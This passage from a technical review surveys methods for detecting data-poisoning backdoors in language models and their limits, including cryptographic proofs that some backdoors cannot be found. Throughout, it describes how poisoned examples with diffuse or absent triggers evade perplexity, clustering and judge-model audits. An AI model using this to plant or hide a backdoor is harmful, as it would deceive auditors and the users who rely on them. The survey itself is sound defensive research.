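Here x is the text and w_i is its i-th word. A high score means the text reads much more naturally without that word, as a film review does without a stray "cf". ONION usually cleans prompts before they reach a model, but an auditor can apply the same score to training examples.

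Text in a Biblical style has many words that are slightly unusual for a modern question, rather than one that stands out, so deleting one leaves the others in place. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, each 10% poisoned. A backdoor triggered by Biblical style still succeeded on 93–99% of triggered questions. ONION also did badly on rare words, the triggers it should suit best. It cut their success rate to 6% on one dataset but left it above 91% on the other three. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 8–25 percentage points, probably because ONION deleted words that the questions needed.

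An auditor can also score whole examples. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter allowed to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of those with a semantic trigger. Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%. The poisoned questions were more predictable than the clean ones.

Even a localized trigger can escape if the word belongs in its setting. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, used "fever" as a trigger that pushed a diagnosis model towards hypertension. A list of symptoms reads perfectly naturally with "fever" in it. Their own filter therefore measures how much each word sways a small, temporary classifier:

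$$\bar S(w,c)=\frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w}\bigl[f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w)\bigr]$$

f_c is the classifier's score for the suspected label c, and T_w is the set of examples that have this label and contain the word w. The filter removes the examples in T_w for the words with the highest averages. This should expose a word like "fever", whose influence on a hypertension diagnosis is out of proportion. It is less suited to a sentence pattern, because removing one word may leave the pattern intact. Biblical style is probably an intermediate case, since it has characteristic words such as "unto". The cut-off is a fixed percentile, so the filter always flags something. In a clean set of film reviews, it would flag words like "wonderful".

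Another kind of filter uses the loss, which is high when the model gives the training answer a low probability. It relies on the model learning its normal task faster than the poison, so that poisoned examples keep a high loss for longer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poisoned answers had a lower loss than the clean ones after two passes through the data, and the filter's AUROC on three tasks was 0.03, 0.00 and 0.00. Reversing the filter would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but an auditor would need to know in advance whether to discard the high-loss or the low-loss examples. Neither choice would have helped much against the attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*.

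### Looking for a separate group

Two older methods use the activations of a model trained on the suspect data. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, describes both. The first, spectral signatures, finds the direction v along which the examples' internal representations R(x) vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

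$$s_i=\langle R(x_i)-\bar R,\ v\rangle^2$$

The examples with the highest scores are suspect if the poison has shifted its examples far in a common direction. The second method, activation clustering, reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups, ideally separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

A repeated string can group otherwise unrelated examples together, because it makes the model process them in a similar way. In the tidal-power corpus, all 200 examples about tidal power would probably lie close together, whether or not the attacker had rewritten them. The main direction of variation might just separate science questions from cookery questions.

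Improta tested both methods on poisoned code generators. The poison left each task description unchanged and replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta calls these attacks triggerless, but the payload appears only for certain kinds of task, which amounts to a diffuse trigger. Neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones in any of the three models. A tool that scans code for known security flaws produced false alarms and misses.

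Zhao and colleagues' results for the filters they tested seem to contradict this. CUBE clusters the model's internal representations, and GraCeFul clusters the gradients of individual examples. GradSentry, their own method, scores each gradient separately. The table gives ranges over the four datasets. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

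| Filter | Rare word, poison found | Rare word, false positives | Biblical style, poison found | Biblical style, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 9–44% | 100% | 20–44% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 0% | 90–100% | about 0% |
| GradSentry | 100% | up to 9% | 100% | up to 9% |

The filters GraCeFul and GradSentry found the Biblical style as easily as the rare word. But the payload of every attack in this test was the same sentence with a link, added to the end of the answer. A simple search for repeated sentences in the answers would have found these attacks too. So the test shows that filters can catch a diffuse trigger when the payload is a localized string.

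GradSentry's score may depend on this payload more than its makers suggest. The gradient of an example is a matrix that shows how training on it would change the model's output layer. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly it pushes in different directions, and the score measures how evenly the push is spread over the k largest:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}$$

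Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from them. A simpler possible explanation is that poisoned answers are longer. Clean answers in these datasets are typically short, while each poisoned answer has an extra sentence. The gradient is a sum with one term for each predicted token, so a longer answer can contribute to it in more directions. If length explains much of the result, an answer about tidal power that the attacker rewrote without changing its length would not stand out.

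The share of poisoned data also matters. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but roughly three in ten of the examples it flagged were clean (average F1 of 82%). The clustering methods did considerably worse at these shares because the poisoned group was too sparse.

### Having a language model read the data

A language model can read every example in a large dataset, which people can't do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) first tested this on a backdoor with the fixed trigger "BadMagick". The judge model read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched one. This removed all the poisoned examples and 6% of the clean ones. Looking for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset also found all the poisoned examples, with no false positives.

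The same defences failed on data that did not visibly mention the subject it made models favour, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. The next table shows the share of poisoned examples that each defence removed across four subjects.

| Defence | What it knows | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | An ordinary reference dataset | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency | A clean version of the same dataset | 4.3–5.4% |
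| Language-model judge | Nothing about the attack | 0.1–1.2% |
| Language-model judge | How the attack works and what it promotes | 1.4–5.8% |

On clean data, the word-frequency filter with an ordinary reference dataset wrongly removed 3.6% of examples, and the uninformed judge removed 7.8%. The filter therefore removed poison only slightly more often than clean text, and the judge removed poison less often than clean text. The judge failed partly because the team had already used the same language model to discard any example with a detectable slant, but an attacker could do the same. Even a classifier trained on labelled poison was right only about 30% of the time at choosing among clean data and the four subjects, compared with 20% for guessing.

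Activation clustering and spectral signatures didn't stop the attack either. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the whole dataset was poisoned, leaving no clean group to separate. In a conditional version, half the examples were poisoned, and the trained models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. This backdoor also survived the fully informed judge.

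An auditor with the training data usually has the model too. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much having both helps. Its agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 23% of the malicious cases by viewing training examples and 1% by querying the models. With every tool available, including running code and testing the model with prompts adapted to the suspected attack, it detected 56%. These figures are rough, since a 1% false positive rate here means a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models.

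The agent could spot a trigger string in the data and then try it on the model. It had more trouble when only 1% of the examples were malicious, because it viewed them one at a time, and 20 random examples have an 18% chance of including a malicious one. A summary of the whole dataset raised detection from 20% to 44% for an agent that could already view examples and query the models.

### 250 documents in a growing corpus

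Reading a sample becomes less useful as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

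The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a three-word Latin trigger gave a similar result. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

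If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens come from 12 million documents, of which one in 48,000 is poisoned. By the 3/p rule, an auditor needs to sample about 144,000 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, the auditor needs about 3.1 million. A single page of gibberish would hardly alarm someone used to reading web text, and a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least twice in the largest model's data requires almost five million documents.

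Counting strings across the entire corpus avoids this problem because it includes all 250 copies of the trigger. But a larger corpus also contains more harmless strings that occur 250 times, so auditors have more candidates to check. A perplexity filter should easily flag the hundreds of random tokens in this attack, though it might miss a payload written in normal prose.

The near-constant number applies to fixed triggers. Souly and colleagues didn't test topics or styles as triggers, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Draganov and colleagues found a different pattern for their hidden preferences, where 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If diffuse poison generally depends on its share of the data, an attacker would have to supply a substantial part of a large corpus, and even a small sample would contain some of it,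 though the auditor would still have to recognize it. However, Draganov and colleagues planted a constant preference in small fine-tuning sets, so their result may be weak evidence about conditional behaviour learned in pretraining.

A backdoor planted in pretraining also may not reach users. Souly and colleagues report that theirs did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

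### Triggers that are not in the data

The audits described so far can find a trigger only if it is in the data. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) shows that a trigger can work without appearing there. The year 1984 triggers malevolent goals in the paper's Terminator model, but the fine-tuning examples contain neither that year nor those goals. Both come from pretraining, where the model learned that the Terminator is the villain of the first film, which is set in 1984.

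No search of the fine-tuning data can find this trigger, the year 1984, because it never appears there. A frequency test therefore has nothing to count. Perplexity filters and clustering can only rank or group the examples in the data, all of which describe benevolent goals. The pretraining data does contain the year and the film's plot, but in reviews and encyclopedia articles that nobody planted or would think to delete.

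An auditor might still notice the material that the model generalizes from. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two other datasets by Betley and colleagues. One contains biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, each harmless in itself, which lead the model to adopt a Hitler persona. The other is about Israeli dishes. A judge with knowledge of the attack removed every poisoned example from both, with false positive rates of 0.07% and 0%, respectively. A word-frequency filter with a clean dataset for comparison caught all of the Hitler facts and none of the dishes. So an auditor who knows what these examples are meant to do can easily recognize them, but one who doesn't would see the second dataset as text about food.

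The Biden backdoor is a milder case. Hughes and colleagues tested it with "Joe Biden", a name that never appears in its training data. An auditor who searched for that exact name would find nothing, but would find phrases such as "POTUS Joe", which are so close that the difference hardly matters. The payload can also be missing from the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made language models learn a behaviour that their pretraining data never showed, so that a dataset's owners could prove that someone had trained on it.

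### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Once somebody has seen the payload, an auditor can work backwards from it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer:

$$\text{score}(z)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

q is the prompt together with the unwanted answer, z is a training example, L is the loss, and H is a matrix describing how the loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A high score means that training on z probably made the answer more likely. The method does not require the poisoned examples to share a string, which makes it promising for topics and styles. But for a backdoor, the auditor first has to catch the model producing the payload.

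The recent evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, without a trigger. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on the full mixture. With a dataset of insecure code, doing so raised the share of "evil" answers roughly tenfold, from about 1%. The paper's interpretability-based method outperformed ordinary influence functions.

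Ranking examples by influence doesn't show why the top ones matter, though. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also used influence scores to raise and lower misalignment, but could not establish what made some examples more influential than others. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the examples were, yet filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models.

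For the "copper lantern" corpus, this would matter little, because anyone reading the top 20 examples would see the phrase. For tidal power, the reader would probably notice the subject, but the honest critical answers would rank highly alongside the rewritten ones. For the Terminator model, the top examples would presumably be benevolent goals, which would not explain the backdoor until the reader thought of the films.

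### When there is no data to audit

Many auditors never see the training data. Developers often release a model's weights without it, and an attacker inside a company could delete the poisoned examples. Some of those examples may still be recoverable from the model, since Bullwinkel and colleagues got backdoored models to repeat poisoned data they had memorized.

Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark for an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no reference model and no assurance that a backdoor exists. Their most successful method was to insert about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, while gradient-based searches never recovered it.

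Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the look-up shows that an auditor can recognize a trigger among many candidates, which is easier than finding one. The difference is small for a single token such as "pls", because an auditor can try the entire vocabulary, but much larger for a phrase.

In the benchmark's most diffuse attack, the model turns negative whenever a conversation concerns one particular person, so there is no inserted token to look up. The strongest of these backdoors succeeded on 55–100% of relevant prompts, depending on the base model. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because an auditor must first suspect the right person. Testing a list of a few thousand public figures would make more sense than testing the model's vocabulary, provided the target is famous enough to be on the list.

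## Are there triggers that no audit can find?

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a backdoor that a better method would find. Cryptographers have proved that some simple networks can contain backdoors that escape every possible method. Whether such results apply to a given model depends largely on how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose honest training produces a model h, and a dishonest trainer produces a backdoored model h̃. An auditor applies some test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored". The test's advantage is

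$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|$$

An advantage of zero means the test flags honest and backdoored models equally often. Undetectability is a much stronger claim if A can read the weights (full access) than if it can only send queries (query access).

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time has more than a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from honest ones. The weights may contain evidence of tampering, but finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited time has only a tiny advantage. The largest advantage any test could have is called the total variation distance. If it is 0.1, an auditor who sees one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can be right at most 55% of the time.

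### Signatures and tampered random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few minor digits.

Their first construction works for any classifier, against auditors with query access. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether the minor digits in an application are a valid signature for the rest of it. If they are, the classifier changes its decision. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that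 secure signatures exist.

This trigger is about as diffuse as possible. Digits that work in one application do nothing in another, because the signature has to match everything else in the input. Seeing old triggered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't produce a trigger, because knowing how to check signatures isn't enough to create them.

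The second construction is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, one that uses random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer of random units. In both, the first layer is random and training adjusts only how the network combines that layer's outputs. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so auditing the data would reveal nothing. For Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other network, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

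These backdoors are computationally undetectable. Researchers later pointed out that someone without the key to the Fourier features backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the backdoor does.

A defender may be able to disrupt a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to every input, which can mask a small alteration. But the defender has to know roughly how large the alteration is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can use a larger one. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive it.

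### A backdoor that honest models also contain

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the stronger, statistical kind of undetectability for networks with many layers. Such a network computes F(x) = g(Ax). The first layer, A, compresses n input numbers into m using random weights that training never changes, and g is the rest of the network. The trainer picks a secret vector z, whose entries are all 1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

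$$F(x+z)=g(Ax+Az)\approx g(Ax)=F(x)$$

The trainer can therefore add z to any input and get nearly the same output. This is the reverse of the loan backdoor, where a small change to the input has a large effect. Adding z could still do harm, for instance by making a system treat two different inputs as a match.

An unlimited search of the weights would find z, but it would find similar vectors in an honest network too. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z, so a random A will almost certainly map some of them close to zero. The dishonest trainer knows one of these vectors, while everyone else would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

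$$\text{distance}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

The distance is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. The strength is the factor by which the trainer can bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can. β measures how unevenly g stretches distances. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to a thousand, the distance is about 0.03 and the strength is extremely large, provided β is moderate.

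The demonstration used much smaller networks. One compressed clothing images from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A classifier built on its output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for a linear model, so the required design can still learn something useful. But at this size the distance formula gives 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1, so neither guarantees much. In a separate test on single random layers, the planted vectors were about a billion times better than anything three fast algorithms found. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable, though they may still be computationally undetectable.

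Language models differ greatly from these networks. The theorem requires a frozen random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. A language model's inputs are whole numbers, one for each token, but its first layer is learned. Adding 1 or −1 to every token's number would also turn a sentence into gibberish, whereas the same change to an image's pixel values only makes it grainy. Even an ordinary classifier with ten categories fails the distance requirement, because its last layer has to compress its input.

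Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction by Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) that does extend to some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The method is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. An auditor who found such circuits in an ordinary language model would already have a reason to reject it.

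### Why poisoning can't hide a trigger this way

None of these attackers relied on poisoned data, the source of most language-model backdoors in this literature. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't give a trigger the same protection.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker collects a sample S of inputs, pairs those with V(x) = 1 with the payload and the rest with normal answers, and trains a model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on x. Now define

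$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

This means training a model on the sample, giving it x, and checking whether the payload appears. If the attack worked, the result nearly always equals V(x), so the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. If the model misses 5% of triggered inputs and produces the payload on 2% of the others, h_S is wrong at most 5% of the time.

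An auditor with a sample similar to the attacker's can therefore run the same training and get a working copy of the trigger rule, using no more examples than the attacker did. It also follows that an efficient attacker can't install a rule by poisoning if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples.

Kaneko assumes that the auditor has full access to the weights and to any standing instructions, knows the training procedure, and has enough computing power to repeat it. Most importantly, the auditor needs correctly labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. An auditor who has hundreds of triggered inputs has already overcome the main difficulty of most audits. Kaneko says the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The theorem would be most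 useful after an incident, when a company has logs of triggered prompts and wants to block new ones.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was that the number in a secret position was at least 512. With the largest sample, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstructions reached 85–93%. In the other version, all 16 numbers were multiplied by secret weights and added together, and the trigger was that the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker's models and the auditor's reconstructions both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized much of their training data but learned no rule that worked on new lists.

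In a further experiment, the auditor started without triggered examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. The auditor used PICCOLO to propose inputs, then labelled them by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it mostly failed. The auditor knew the payload, and Kaneko did not try this version with a topic or a style as the trigger.

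The theorem also requires that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor. It does not apply to the Terminator model, because the year that triggers that model's behaviour never appears in the fine-tuning data.

### Backdoors written into the weights

Attackers who can modify a model's files can also write a backdoor directly into its weights, without training. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that AI agents with no reference model flagged 91.4% of models edited this way and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That is a good result for a hard task, but if one model in a thousand had been edited, the agents would raise about 106 false alarms for each real detection.

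Comparing the model with its original weights is more reliable. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor planted by whoever trained the original model, as in the bank example.

### Complexity and how often the trigger fires

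In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the backdoored model freely but give the defender the easier job of judging one input at a time. The attacker picks an original function f and a distribution of inputs. One input, x\*, is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function f\* that gives a different answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

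Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that f and f\* come from. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "fire if the prompt is longer than t tokens" has VC dimension 1. These rules can label a single 100-token prompt either way, since t = 50 makes the rule fire and t = 150 doesn't. But if there is also a 200-token prompt, no value of t makes the rule fire on only the shorter one. If the rules can also set a maximum length, the VC dimension is 2. They can then label any two prompts of different lengths in all four ways, but they can't label three in every way, because no rule fires on the shortest and longest without also firing on the middle one.

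For a class with VC dimension d, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender learns from random samples of the suspect function's behaviour, predicts its answer on the input in question, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. This works when ε is small because the samples will rarely include an input on which the backdoor changes the answer. In the published proof, the defender's chance of error is about 15dε. With d = 1,000, that is 1.5% if the backdoor fires on one input in a million, but the guarantee is worthless if it fires on one in 10,000.

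Rarity makes a red-teamer's job harder, but it helps this defender, who already has the suspicious input.

The guarantee is hard to use for language models. The class has to contain the whole model as well as the trigger rule, so d is probably in the billions. If d is one billion, the error stays below 5% only if the backdoor fires on fewer than one input in 300 billion. A random five-token string is rare enough to be such a trigger, but a topic that appears in one prompt in a thousand is far too common.

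The defence may also require an impractical amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, but that if secure obfuscation is possible, none exists for general circuits. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which the game does not allow. If it did, the attacker could make detection impossible.

Looking at how a function reaches its answer can be much faster. In a decision tree, which is a series of yes/no questions, a rare exception has to be at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to check the path's length. But the paper also gives a logical formula that misbehaves on exactly one input, even though every combination of signals at each of its gates is common on random inputs. A monitor that checked each component separately for unusual activity would miss that input.

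### Is a diffuse trigger a complex one?

VC dimension can also describe the trigger rule alone. A class of N rules can label at most log₂N inputs in every possible way, which gives the upper limits in the table. The other values are exact.

| Trigger rule | Kind | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is longer than some number of tokens | Diffuse | 1 |
| One known feature, such as "fruit", is above some level | Diffuse | 1 |
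| The number in one of 16 positions is at least 512 | Localized | at most 4 |
| The prompt contains a particular string of five tokens | Localized | at most 74 |
| A secret weighted sum of 16 numbers has a large remainder | Diffuse | at most 160 |
| A weighted sum of 4,096 activations is above some level | Diffuse | 4,097 |

Diffuse triggers appear at both ends of the table. A topic is a simpler rule than a five-token string if the model already has a feature for it, but a more complex one if the auditor has to consider every direction in the activations. Kaneko's tests on published attacks also suggest that diffuse triggers can be easy to learn. Given labelled examples, the auditor reconstructed a trigger based on sentence structure with 84% accuracy and one based on style with 80%, close to the attacker's own 86% and 79%.

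The secret weighted sum has a far lower VC dimension than the last rule in the table, yet neither an attacker nor an auditor could learn it. VC dimension measures how many examples are enough to identify a rule with unlimited time to compare the possibilities. A few hundred examples would probably identify the secret weights, but ordinary training can't find them, and trying every combination would take 2¹⁶⁰ attempts.
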